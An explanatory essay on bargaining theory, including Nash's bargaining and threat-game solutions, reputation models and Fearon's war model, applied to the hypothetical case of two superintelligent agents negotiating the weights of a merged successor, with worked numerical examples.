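# Threat points and renegotiation-proofness in bargaining between superintelligent agents

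## The claim that only terms matching power will last

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the benefits of an agreement when each would prefer a different division. Economists developed it for wages, prices and treaties. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to a more speculative case, in which two superintelligent agents with different goals compete for the same resources. Such agents could fight, trade or split the territory. Unlike humans, they might also be able to build a single new agent that pursues both goals, called the merged successor, and hand over everything they own to it.

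Before the two parents build the successor, they have to settle how much it will care about each parent's goal. A common answer is that the terms have to match power, meaning what each agent could secure for itself, or inflict on the other, without an agreement. The usual reason is that an agent with worse terms than its power could get would sooner or later demand better ones. According to this stability claim, the parties will renegotiate any terms outside the range set by power, so only terms within it will last. Whether the claim is true depends largely on what the parties can enforce and whether they can still leave after agreeing.

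### Paperclips and thumbtacks

A well-known version of the merger appears in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculative essay that Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, they have several reasons not to fight. Either could lose and disappear. Both would spend resources on weapons, and even the winner might be left vulnerable to attack by a third party. A losing superintelligence might do something drastic, such as destroying the universe. If both can predict who would win, fighting is also unnecessary.

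So if the paperclip agent has a 60% chance of winning and both agents agree on the odds, they merge by rewriting themselves as one agent that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The essay argues that this is better than a treaty giving each side half the universe, because some resources are better for paperclips and others for thumbtacks, and one owner can put each to its best use without trading. A single agent can also present a united front to outsiders.

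The idea was ten years old by then. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. By merging instead of trading, companies avoid some of the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, but they take on the permanent cost of managers and staff who pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid that last problem by creating a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (the numerical scales on which each ranks outcomes). They would only have to check the new AI once, while they were building it.

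In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues at greater length than either text that the weights must follow power. Suppose that several factions are racing for control of the future, and that each values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. A faction with a 20% chance of winning can expect 20 from the race, so it will reject any compromise worth less than 20 to it. Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even if this offends ordinary ideas of fairness.

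Later in the Slate Star Codex essay, superintelligences in different universes form a pact whose terms need not match power. The strong ones may choose to give the weak ones extra weight, because each might have turned out weak and would then have benefited from a general policy of generosity. This reasoning depends on an unusual theory of rational choice, but it shows that not everyone who likes the merger story thinks strength has to set the terms.

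### Bargaining and enforcement

Any conflict of this kind contains two problems. The bargaining problem is to choose one of the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, when no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The enforcement problem is to reach the chosen outcome without anyone cheating.

The stability claim supports its answer to the bargaining problem (the terms should follow power) with an assumption about enforcement (nothing stops a dissatisfied party from reopening the terms). If the parties could enforce any agreement perfectly and forever, a 50-50 merger would last as long as a 60-40 one. Power might still influence which of the two they signed, but it would not affect how long the agreement lasted.

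This matters more for AI than for most human disputes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to diplomacy. It raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot. An irreversible merger would be an extreme example, since the parents would no longer exist to object.

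When nobody can compel the parties to keep an agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Much of the argument about power depends on which agreements meet this condition.

### A war over 100 units

Suppose two agents, A and B, both want a prize of 100 units of resources. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. A wins with probability 0.6. Each agent values resources linearly, so twice as many units are worth twice as much to it.

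Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the agents receive if they never agree, here (48, 32). These add up to 80, so an agreement that avoids the war and preserves all 100 units leaves 20 more to divide. A will accept any share above 48. B will accept any share above 32, which leaves A with less than 68. The bargaining set consists of the efficient agreements that give each agent at least its disagreement payoff. Here it contains every division of the 100 units in which A gets between 48 and 68.

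The best-known rule for picking one of them is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If A's share is x, A gains x − 48 and B gains 68 − x. The product is largest at x = 58, where each side gains 10 and the prize divides 58-42. The essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives the general result that when the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line, as they do here, the Nash solution and its main alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both amount to maximising the total surplus and splitting it equally.

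The answer differs slightly from the odds of victory because the war hurts A more. Without any destruction, A could expect 60 units from fighting and B 40. Destroying 20 units lowers A's expectation by 12 and B's by 8, since A is more likely to end up owning the damaged prize. With an equal split of the gain, A's share is 60 plus half the difference between B's loss and A's loss, or 60 + (8 − 12)/2 = 58. The 60-40 merger of the paperclip story therefore requires equal losses as well as agreed odds. If war took 10 units from each agent whoever won, for example, the disagreement point would be (50, 30) and the equal split would be 60-40.

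The bargaining set also changes with the agents' attitude to risk. Suppose that each agent's utility is the square root of its resources, so each extra unit matters less. War is then only as good as a guaranteed 28.8 units for A and a guaranteed 12.8 for B, so both agents prefer any division that gives A between 28.8 and 87.2 units. Tomasik argues more generally that agents with diminishing returns have more to gain from compromise, because it works like insurance. He also describes the opposite case, an agent whose utility rises with the square of its resources. If both A and B were like that, any fixed division of the 100 units would leave at least one of them preferring war. Both could still do better than war by holding a lottery for the undamaged prize at the same 60-40 odds, provided that the loser honoured the result.

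An outside option is what an agent gets if it leaves the bargaining or the agreement for good. In the war example it coincides with the disagreement point, because fighting is the only alternative to a deal, but in a labour dispute the two differ. The workers' disagreement payoff is the strike pay they live on during the strike, while their outside option is what they would get by quitting for another job.

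### Equilibrium, minimax and the folk theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose A and B each name a demand at the same moment. If the demands add up to no more than 100, each gets what it asked for; otherwise, there is war. Demands of 50 and 50 are in equilibrium. If A asks for less, it gets less, and if it asks for more, it sets off a war worth only 48 to A. The same reasoning works for 58-42, 65-35 and every other division in the bargaining set, so equilibrium by itself doesn't favour the division that matches the odds. Tomasik notes that his own example has infinitely many equilibria, and he uses Nash's solution to choose among them.

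A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. If the worst B can do is attack, A can fight back and expect 48, so A's minimax payoff is 48. If B also had a weapon that would ruin the whole prize whatever A did, A's minimax payoff would be zero. Nash's threat game models how the ability to do such damage affects the terms of an agreement.

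The folk theorem concerns games that the same players repeat without a known end. If the players care enough about the future, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff can be the average result of some equilibrium. The threat of punishment sustains these equilibria. Suppose a new prize of 100 arrives every period, the agents have been dividing each one 50-50, and A could seize 90 in one period by surprise. B answers any seizure with war in every later period. A can therefore have 50 in every period, or 90 once and then 48 in each period of war. It prefers the even split if it values each period at least 95% as much as the one before, so an even split can be self-enforcing even though A is stronger. The weakness of this threat is that endless war is bad for B too, so both agents would have a reason to call it off once it had begun.

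### Merger weights are not shares

The phrase "a 60-40 merger" can mean that the successor produces 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks. It can also refer to the merger weights, which are the numbers the successor multiplies each parent's utility by before adding them.

The case for building the successor around weights rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In the version given in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), an agent acting for several principals with the same initial beliefs has an efficient policy when it maximises a fixed, weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights or imply that resources will be divided in proportion to them.

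In the linear example, weighting the two goals by power doesn't divide the units by power. Let the successor give A's utility a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and let x be the number of units that serve A's goal. The successor maximises 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), or 40 + 0.2x. This rises with every unit that goes to A, so A gets all 100 and B gets nothing. B could have expected 32 from a war, so it wouldn't sign. Equal weights are hardly better, because the successor is then indifferent among all divisions, and the slightest difference in how hard the two goals are to serve could lead it to give everything to one side.

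With logarithmic utilities, the successor instead maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(100 − x). At the maximum, an extra unit adds the same amount to the weighted sum whichever agent receives it, so 0.6/x = 0.4/(100 − x), and x = 60. The shares match the weights here because each agent's marginal utility is inversely proportional to its share. The effect of the weights also depends on the arbitrary scale of each utility function. Doubling A's utility function leaves A's preferences unchanged, but with the weight still at 0.6, A's gains count twice as much in the sum.

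When resources differ in kind, the weights act more like an exchange rate. With linear utilities and 60-40 weights, the successor uses each resource for A's goal unless it would produce more than 1.5 times as much utility for B as for A. The final shares depend on which resources the universe contains, and could be 60-40, 90-10 or 30-70.

Dai noticed a related difficulty within two months of proposing the merger. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) gives an example in which one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. A successor that maximises the sum of the two utilities will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. The AI with the worse prospects can predict this, so it refuses to merge. It would agree only to something close to an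 even chance for each goal, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities never strictly prefers such a gamble to both of the certain outcomes.

The parents can get around this by drawing lots before they build anything. In the linear war example, a lottery that produces a pure A-maximiser with probability 0.58 and a pure B-maximiser otherwise gives the two agents expected payoffs of 58 and 42. But this works only if the result is enforced. If A loses the draw and can still fight, it will start the war, because it expects 48 from fighting and zero from accepting the result. B would do the same if it lost, since it expects 32 from war. Neither would have a reason to attack under an actual 58-42 division, so arrangements with the same expected payoffs can differ in whether they are self-enforcing.

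Differences in belief also cause trouble. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. An attempt uses up something worth 2 units of utility and the contents are worth 3, so each AI would make an attempt on its own. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. An attempt would then have an expected return of 1.35, so the successor would leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate. Critch and Russell show that Harsanyi's theorem fails when the principals start from different beliefs. An efficient successor then has to shift its priorities over time towards the principal whose beliefs have predicted events better.

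### Three readings of the stability claim

People who say that only terms matching power will last may have any of three claims in mind, and the war example separates them.

The exit reading, the most modest, is that a party will reopen the terms if it would do better by leaving. In the example, a 45-55 division would not last, because A could get 48 by fighting, but 50-50 and 67-33 both could. Tomasik's argument from the odds of victory supports only this reading, since it sets a minimum for each faction and leaves open how to divide the rest. Even this reading assumes that A can still fight after signing, with roughly the same prospects as before.

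On the single-point reading, only one division matches the parties' power, and they will abandon all the others. Someone who insists on 60-40, or on 58-42, when 50-50 is on offer needs to believe this, but it's much harder to defend. A might threaten war unless B raises A's share from 50 to 58, but carrying out the threat would leave A 2 units worse off, so B has some reason to doubt it. The point must also depend on how well the parties' values fit together, not just on their odds of victory. Tomasik works through a dispute between two factions with an 80% and a 20% chance of winning, in which each can give up things it cares little about in exchange for things it cares about more. Nash's solution gives them roughly 88 and 34, on scales where each faction's total victory is worth 100.

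In another of his cases, a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, which suggests that a third of the resources should go to staples. Suppose someone then finds a way to fit paperclips inside staples. The staple maximiser can offer to put paperclips inside its staples in return for more than a third, although its chances in a fight haven't changed. A defender of the single-point reading can count this leverage as power, but then "terms match power" comes close to meaning "terms match whatever the parties would agree to".

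Under the shifting-power reading, the parties reopen the terms whenever the balance of power changes. The table shows how the example changes with A's chance of winning when the war still destroys 20 units.

| A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Shares for A that beat war | A's share if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
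| 60% | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 | 58 |
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 56 to 76 | 66 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 64 to 84 | 74 |

Suppose the agents settle on 58-42 and A's chance of winning a war then rises to 70%. On the shifting-power reading, A demands a new deal, perhaps 66-34. On the exit reading, A keeps the old deal, because 58 is still more than the 56 it could expect from war. A has a reason to leave only if its chance rises above 72.5%, and B has one only if A's chance falls below 47.5%. Because war destroys value, the old terms survive moderate shifts in power, and the more destructive the war, the larger the shifts they can survive.

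Parties who expect such changes can also allow for them in advance. Tomasik counts a faction's potential for growth as part of its power, and advises a small but growing movement not to settle early for too little. The drifting priorities that Critch and Russell describe can also be agreed in advance. If a successor's priorities change by a rule that both parents accepted at the start, it is still carrying out the original agreement, even if its priorities are completely different after a thousand years.

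## The case that threats fix one outcome

In the war over 100 units, A could threaten to fight unless B raised A's share from 50 to 58, but B had reason to doubt that A would fight. The mathematician John Nash modeled agents who can remove such doubts by committing in advance to carry out their threats. In his model, the agents' ability to hurt each other leads to exactly one division, so the model is the best available argument for the single-point reading of the stability claim.

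### Four conditions and one formula

Nash began with a simpler problem. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without its consent, so the disagreement point is fixed. He assumed that the two bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then looked for a rule that would pick an agreement in every such case and would meet four conditions:

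- The agreement is efficient.
- Changing the units or the zero point of either party's utility function makes no difference to the agreement.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- If the rule picks an agreement from a large set, and some of the other agreements then become unavailable, it still picks the same one.

Only one rule meets all four conditions, the same rule that gave 58-42 in the war example. It picks the agreement that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs.

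To prove this, we can choose the scales so that disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the agreement with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No other agreement can be worth more than 2 in total, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would then have a larger product. So every agreement lies in a larger, symmetrical set in which the payoffs add up to at most 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the rule to pick (1, 1) from that larger set. By the fourth condition, it must also pick (1, 1) from the original set.

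Nash illustrated the formula with Bill and Jack, who can barter their possessions but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat in return for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales have no common unit, so this doesn't mean that Bill gets the better deal. If they could pay each other, and each valued money in proportion to the amount, they would make the trade with the largest total value and use a payment to equalise their profits.

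Other economists have rejected or replaced the fourth condition and so arrived at different rules. These disputes matter less for two agents who can transfer resources. Kalai and Kalai (*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, 2011) point out that all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions coincide when the players can make side payments and care only about the expected amount of money. They count a "multitude" of solutions for games without side payments.

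Nash also reached the same point without using the four conditions. In the demand game described earlier, every division in the bargaining set is an equilibrium. In 1953 Nash published a remedy, which was to make the agents slightly unsure how many units there are, so that demands adding up to 99 might turn out to be too much. Asking for one more unit then raises the risk of war by the same amount whichever agent asks for it. But the agent that gains more from a peaceful settlement loses more if the talks fail, so it has the stronger reason to lower its demand. The demands are in equilibrium only when both agents gain the same amount over war. As the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, the demands approach 58 and 42.

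### A threat to sabotage

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. First, each player independently commits to a threat, the action it will take if they fail to agree. The payoffs that would result if both threats were carried out are the threat point. The players then receive the payoffs that the Nash solution assigns with the threat point as the disagreement point. Each player therefore chooses a threat for its effect on the settlement.

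Suppose A and B must each choose whether to build or to sabotage the other's work. The table gives the payoffs without an agreement, with A's first.

| | B builds | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 60, 40 | 20, 30 |
| A sabotages | 50, 10 | 15, 5 |

Building strictly dominates sabotage for both agents, meaning each does better by building whatever the other does. If B builds, A gets 60 from building and 50 from sabotage. If B sabotages, A gets 20 from building and 15 from sabotage. If A builds, B gets 40 from building and 30 from sabotage. If A sabotages, B gets 10 from building and 5 from sabotage. Two agents that couldn't make commitments would therefore both build, giving A 60 and B 40, which is already efficient.

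Now the agents can commit to threats before they negotiate. Utility is transferable, so they can divide the total of 100 however they like, and the Nash bargaining solution gives each agent the same gain over its threat-point payoff.

| Who threatens sabotage | Threat point | Left to divide | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60, 40 | 0 | 60-40 |
| Only B | 20, 30 | 50 | 45-55 |
| Only A | 50, 10 | 40 | 70-30 |
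| Both | 15, 5 | 80 | 55-45 |

Making a threat gains B 15 units and A 10 units, whether or not the other agent also makes one. So both threaten sabotage that neither would choose for its own sake, and they settle on 55-45. The possibility of sabotage moves 5 units from A to B, even though neither agent carries it out.

### The game of payoff differences

A quicker way to find the settlement is to use the gap between the agents' payoffs at the threat point, which stays the same when both gain equally from an agreement. Their payoffs in the settlement always add up to 100, so each agent wants a threat point that puts it as far ahead of the other as possible. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game over the difference between A's and B's payoffs in the original game.

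| A's payoff minus B's | B builds | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 20 | −10 |
| A sabotages | 40 | 10 |

A wants a high number and always does better in the bottom row, while B wants a low number and always does better in the right-hand column. Those choices give 10, the value of this zero-sum difference game. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit the general formula to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. If s is the largest total the players can produce and d is the value of the difference game, A receives (s + d)/2 and B receives (s − d)/2. Here s is 100 and d is 10, so A receives 55 and B receives 45.

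Under the formula, a threat shifts the settlement by half the difference between the harm it would do to the target and the harm it would do to the agent making it. A threat is therefore worth making only if it would hurt the target more, and one that would hurt both agents equally leaves the settlement unchanged. When B adds its threat to A's, A's disagreement payoff falls by 35, from 50 to 15, and B's falls by 5, from 10 to 5, so the settlement moves by 15 in B's favour.

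The outcome therefore depends on relative harm, which can differ from what each side could secure for itself. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, each of two players can guarantee itself an average payoff of zero and no more, and the set of possible payoffs is symmetrical. The largest available total is 3. Player 1 has a move that leads to payoffs of either (2, 1) or (−1, −2), depending on what player 2 does. Either way, player 1 finishes one unit ahead. The formula therefore gives player 1 two units and player 2 one, although the symmetry would suggest 1.5 each.

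A threat can be worth much less if carrying it out would hurt the party making it. Kohlberg and Neyman also consider a regulator whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. If the regulator loses nothing by withholding approval, they value its position at 25% of the total output. If withholding approval without a valid reason would bring the regulator an expected punishment equal to half of the lost output, the value falls to 6.25%.

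Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, prove that a generalised version of Nash's solution exists for any number of players, but there may be several solutions when three or more players bargain without being able to transfer utility. Even in theory, a merger of three AIs under those conditions might have no single point that matches their power.

### Doomsday buttons

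People discussing AI mergers online have made the same argument informally. They reason that if a paperclip maximiser has a button that could destroy half of what the other AI values, the merged successor will care more about paperclips. The maximiser never has to press the button, because both sides take the possible damage into account when they negotiate.

Nash's theory supports this when the button hurts the target more than the owner. In the war example, suppose that B gets a button that would cut A's payoff from war by half, from 48 to 24, and would cost B 4 of the 32 units it expects. If B commits to pressing it, the threat point becomes (24, 28), which leaves 48 units to divide equally. A now gets 48 and B gets 52, although B still has only a 40% chance of winning the war. If pressing the button cost B 24 units as well, the settlement would remain at 58-42. A doomsday device that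 reduced both payoffs to zero would lead to an even split, because A, with more to expect from a war, would lose more. (These are divisions of resources. Turning them into merger weights still takes the further step described earlier.)

Rewarding the owner of a button also gives everyone a reason to build one. The usual reply is that rational agents can foresee the whole arms race, including the losses it would cause, and agree on its expected result without running it. Nash's theory can't be used to settle this disagreement, since it takes the players' available moves as given. Kalai and Kalai's version includes the incentive as an axiom, which says that giving a player an additional strategy can never reduce that player's payoff. They justify this as natural for an arbiter who wants the players to reveal all their options. In ordinary games without binding agreements, an extra option can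 leave its owner worse off.

### What the agents have to be able to bind

The 55-45 settlement depends on two kinds of commitment. The first is each agent's commitment to carry out its threat if the talks fail. If they failed after both agents had threatened sabotage, each would prefer to build instead. A would get 20 rather than 15 by building even if B carried out its threat, and if both relented they would be back at 60 and 40. An agent that expected the other to relent would therefore have no reason to make concessions to avoid sabotage. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that agents can't back out of their threats.

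The agreement also has to be binding, which Kalai and Kalai list first among the limits of their solution. The stability claim assumes that agreements are not binding. If A and B had already signed a binding agreement for 60-40, nothing in Nash's theory would lead them to replace it with 55-45, even though B could have got more by making its threat before signing. So the theory can explain why agents would agree on one particular division, but not why they would abandon a different one.

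Nash also restricts which commitments come first. The agents can bind themselves to an action if the talks fail, but not to a final demand. Without this restriction, B could commit to sabotage and also to refusing anything less than 79 units. A's best alternative would be to build while B sabotaged, for a payoff of 20, so A would do better to accept the remaining 21. A could of course try the same trick first. It isn't obvious why superintelligent agents would be able to make one sort of commitment and not the other. (Some agents might also adopt a policy of refusing to respond to threats at all.)

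### A small chance of stubbornness

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, reach Nash's settlement in a model where agents can imitate any combination of demand and threat. Two players interact repeatedly. In each round, each player states a demand and chooses an action, and both receive the payoffs from those actions until they reach a deal. Either can accept the other's current offer at any moment, and they then sign an enforceable contract that fixes their payoffs permanently.

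If both players are certain to be rational, this model doesn't predict a particular division. Abreu and Pearce show that a version of the folk theorem applies to the efficient agreements. In the sabotage example, the minimax payoffs are 20 for A and 10 for B, so if both agents are patient, A's share could be almost anything between 20 and 90.

The model then gives each player a small probability of being a stubborn type, which follows a fixed bargaining strategy whether or not that benefits it. At the start, each player announces a posture, which in the simplest version is a demand and an action to repeat until the other side accepts. A stubborn player announces its real posture and sticks to it, but a rational player can announce the same posture and pretend to be stubborn. On each side, one of the possible stubborn types has to hold the posture that Nash's theory recommends, which for A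 means demanding 55 and sabotaging in the meantime.

Suppose that A announces this posture and B also sabotages, but demands 50 instead of 45. The demands add up to 105, so a war of attrition begins, in which each side waits for the other to give in. It works as follows:

1. Both agents receive the payoffs from mutual sabotage, 15 for A and 5 for B, for as long as they hold out. A's demand leaves 45 for B, and B's demand leaves 50 for A. If either agent departs from its posture, it reveals that it is rational, and in equilibrium it ends up with what the other has offered. So the only real choice is whether to give in now or later.
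2. B loses 40 units per period by waiting, since it could have 45 and is getting 5. A loses 35, since it could have 50 and is getting 15. Each hopes to win the 5 units per period that separate the two offers.
3. A rational agent can't plan to give in at a predictable time, because the other would simply wait for it. Instead, each gives in at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. If r is the interest rate at which both discount the future, A's rate has to be 40r/5 = 8r to make waiting worthwhile for B. B's rate has to be 35r/5 = 7r.
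4. The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Its reputation for stubbornness grows at the rate at which it would have given in if it were rational, so A's grows at 8r and B's at 7r.
5. Both reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment, because a rational agent has no reason to keep waiting for an opponent that will never give in. If they start out equal, B's grows too slowly to keep up. The only way to balance them is for B to give in at the very beginning with some probability. If it doesn't, its reputation jumps by enough to catch up with A's.

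The last step has a surprisingly large effect. If each agent initially believes the other has a one in 100 million chance of being stubborn, B gives in at once with 90% probability. This probability approaches 100% as stubborn types become rarer. A greedier demand makes things worse for B. If B asks for 70 instead of 50, the rates become 1.6r for A and 0.6r for B, and B gives in at once with 99.999% probability.

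The sabotage matters as much as the demand. If B kept building while it waited, A would receive 50 per period during the dispute, the same as B was offering. A would lose nothing by holding out, so B could hardly expect A to give in.

The game of payoff differences explains why A's position is strong. Suppose that B asks for k units more than 45. Each agent then gains k if the other concedes, so the one that loses more by waiting is at a disadvantage. If A and B receive payoffs a and b during the dispute, B loses 45 − b by waiting and A loses 55 − k − a. B's loss is larger whenever a − b is greater than 10 − k. A's sabotage keeps A at least 10 units ahead whatever B does, so B loses more for every positive k. B can protect its 45 units in the same way with its own Nash posture. The expected payoffs therefore approach 55 for A and 45 for B as the probability of stubbornness goes to zero.

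Abreu and Pearce prove this in general and extend it to stubborn types whose demands and actions change over time or respond to the opponent. The result doesn't require the agents to be especially patient, and it hardly depends on which other stubborn types exist. But it does require that neither agent be overwhelmingly more likely to be stubborn than the other. And if two AIs could inspect each other's code and rule out stubbornness completely, there would again be many equilibria.

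Enforceable contracts are also essential. Without them, an agent can't guarantee the other any particular share of the future. Once both have revealed that they are rational, the folk theorem applies, as in any ordinary repeated game. Abreu and Pearce cite the economist Jimmy Chan's work showing that a folk theorem can survive in repeated games without contracts even when one player might be a stubborn type.

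Their next article, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), addresses the weakest part of Nash's original theory, the commitment to carry out threats. It first formalises a suggestion that Nash made but didn't pursue about how to select an equilibrium in his two-stage game. It then applies similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts and finds that enforcing threats there is "much less problematic". The 2007 model suggests why. In Nash's game, agents have to carry out their threats after the talks have failed, when doing so can no longer achieve anything. In a repeated game, they sabotage each other while they are still bargaining. An agent that stopped early would reveal that it is rational and weaken its position, so it has a reason to continue.

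### Strikes, delays and other equilibria

Other economists have modeled bargaining in which the parties can hurt each other during the talks, but without stubborn types, and they find no single outcome. In *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1991) model wage negotiations in which a union decides in every period whether to strike. Although the union and the firm are both rational and fully informed, in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before they agree. Haller and Holden (1990) also found many equilibria in a similar model of wage bargaining.

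Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, generalise these results. In their model, two players take turns proposing a permanent division of an income stream, and an accepted proposal is binding. After each rejection, they play a "disagreement game" that determines their payoffs for that period, and then the other player proposes.

If the payoffs after each rejection were fixed in advance, there would be only one equilibrium division. The responder would accept any offer at least as good as rejecting it, so the proposer would offer just enough to be accepted and keep the rest. But when players can choose their actions in the disagreement game, what happens after a rejection can depend on what the players did earlier. Different expectations about what follows a rejection lead to different divisions, and each set of expectations can be self-fulfilling.

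Busch and Wen's formulas give a wide range of equilibrium outcomes for the sabotage example. In the equilibrium that is worst for A, B sabotages while A builds whenever A rejects an offer, so A gets 20 for that period. Whenever B rejects an offer, both build and B gets 40. Only the responder's payoff affects what the proposer has to offer, so the agents bargain as if the disagreement point were (20, 40). If they are patient, they split the remaining 40 units almost equally, so A gets about 40 and B about 60. B is willing to sabotage, even though this lowers its own payoff in that period, because otherwise the two will switch to an equilibrium that is worse for B.

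In the equilibrium that is worst for B, the roles are reversed. A gets 60 when it rejects an offer and B gets only 10, which leads to a division of about 75-25. Patient agents can also settle on any division in between. Nash's 55-45 is in this range, but so are 50-50, 60-40 and 70-30.

An outcome worth 50 to A and 30 to B can even be an equilibrium, although the agents lose 20 of the 100 units to sabotage before they reach a deal. Neither makes a reasonable offer sooner, because both expect that whoever did so would be punished with a switch to their own worst equilibrium. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, note that some equilibria in models of this kind involve no agreement at all. They also show that immediate agreement may be inefficient when one player is more patient than the other, because both can gain by trading present payoffs for future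 ones.

Some negotiations have fewer equilibria. Busch and Wen give the example of a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the gain from cheating is large enough, there's no way to compensate a player for cooperating after a rejection, and the players agree immediately on a unique division. The sabotage example is different because both agents prefer to build anyway, so building after a rejection needs no compensation.

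Both sides assume that the final agreement is enforceable and that the agents can harm each other until they sign it. They differ mainly on whether the agents have any doubt about each other's rationality. Abreu and Pearce treat their result as a way of choosing among the many equilibria that Busch and Wen found. The result is strong if a tiny chance of stubbornness is realistic, but it has little bearing on agents that have no such doubts. Neither model gives the agents a better alternative outside the relationship. Such an alternative could set a minimum for the terms without otherwise changing them.

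The role of commitment also remains in dispute. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) modelled Nash's threat game as a series of alternating offers with some risk that the talks would break down. They analysed one version in which the players are committed to their threats and another in which they aren't. Both gave results that differed from the standard ones. Houba and Bolt could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which they conclude were implicit in the standard analysis. Commitment matters in the sabotage example because, if the talks ended for good and neither agent had bound itself to a threat, both would go back to building, and B would get 40 instead of 45.

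## The case that settlements out of line with power are overturned

The threat models assume that the final agreement is binding, but political scientists who study war usually assume that it isn't. No court or police force has authority over states, so a settlement between them has to be self-enforcing. A strong state with a poor settlement can use force to get a better one, as the stability claim predicts. Models of war are the most direct support for that claim.

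### The range that war leaves open

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight, since war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. He represented a dispute as a line from 0 to 1, where state A prefers higher points and state B prefers lower ones. Let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of war to A and B. War is then worth p − c₁ to A and 1 − p − c₂ to B. A prefers peace at any point above p − c₁, and B prefers it at any point below p + c₂. These limits are c₁ + c₂ apart, so as long as war costs something, some settlement is better for both.

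In the war over 100 units, the limits are 60 − 12 = 48 and 60 + 8 = 68, the same bargaining set as before. Fearon's derivation assumes that the issue is divisible, that neither side enjoys risk for its own sake, and that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently.

The width of the range depends on how much war destroys relative to what is at stake. If war destroyed 1 unit instead of 20, war would be worth 59.4 to A and 39.6 to B, and A's share would have to lie between 59.4 and 60.4. The single-point reading of the stability claim is therefore nearly true when war destroys very little. Someone who expects war between superintelligent agents to do little damage has better grounds for insisting on 60-40 than someone who expects it to be ruinous.

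The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* (2025) applies Fearon's theory to the race between states to build superintelligence. It describes the alternative to war as a split roughly in proportion to military strength. Such a split always falls inside Fearon's range, because p lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂, but his model does not favour it over other divisions in that range.

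### Who can force a revision

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models what happens when the parties already have a settlement that lies outside the range. Two states start with a division of territory and take turns proposing a new one. The state that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack. While they bargain, each state continues to receive the income from the territory it already holds. The bargaining can go on forever, but an attack ends it, and the winner takes all the territory.

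Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would do better by fighting than by accepting the existing division. At most one state can be dissatisfied, since the two war payoffs add up to less than the whole. If neither state is dissatisfied, the division stays as it is, because neither can credibly threaten war. If one is, the other offers it just enough to make peace as good for it as war. When both sides know each other's costs, the dissatisfied state accepts the offer instead of fighting.

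The table applies this to the 100 units.

| A's current share | Who would rather fight | A's share after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, which expects 48 from war | 48 |
| 50 | Neither | 50 |
| 60 | Neither | 60 |
| 75 | B, which holds 25 and expects 32 from war | 68 |

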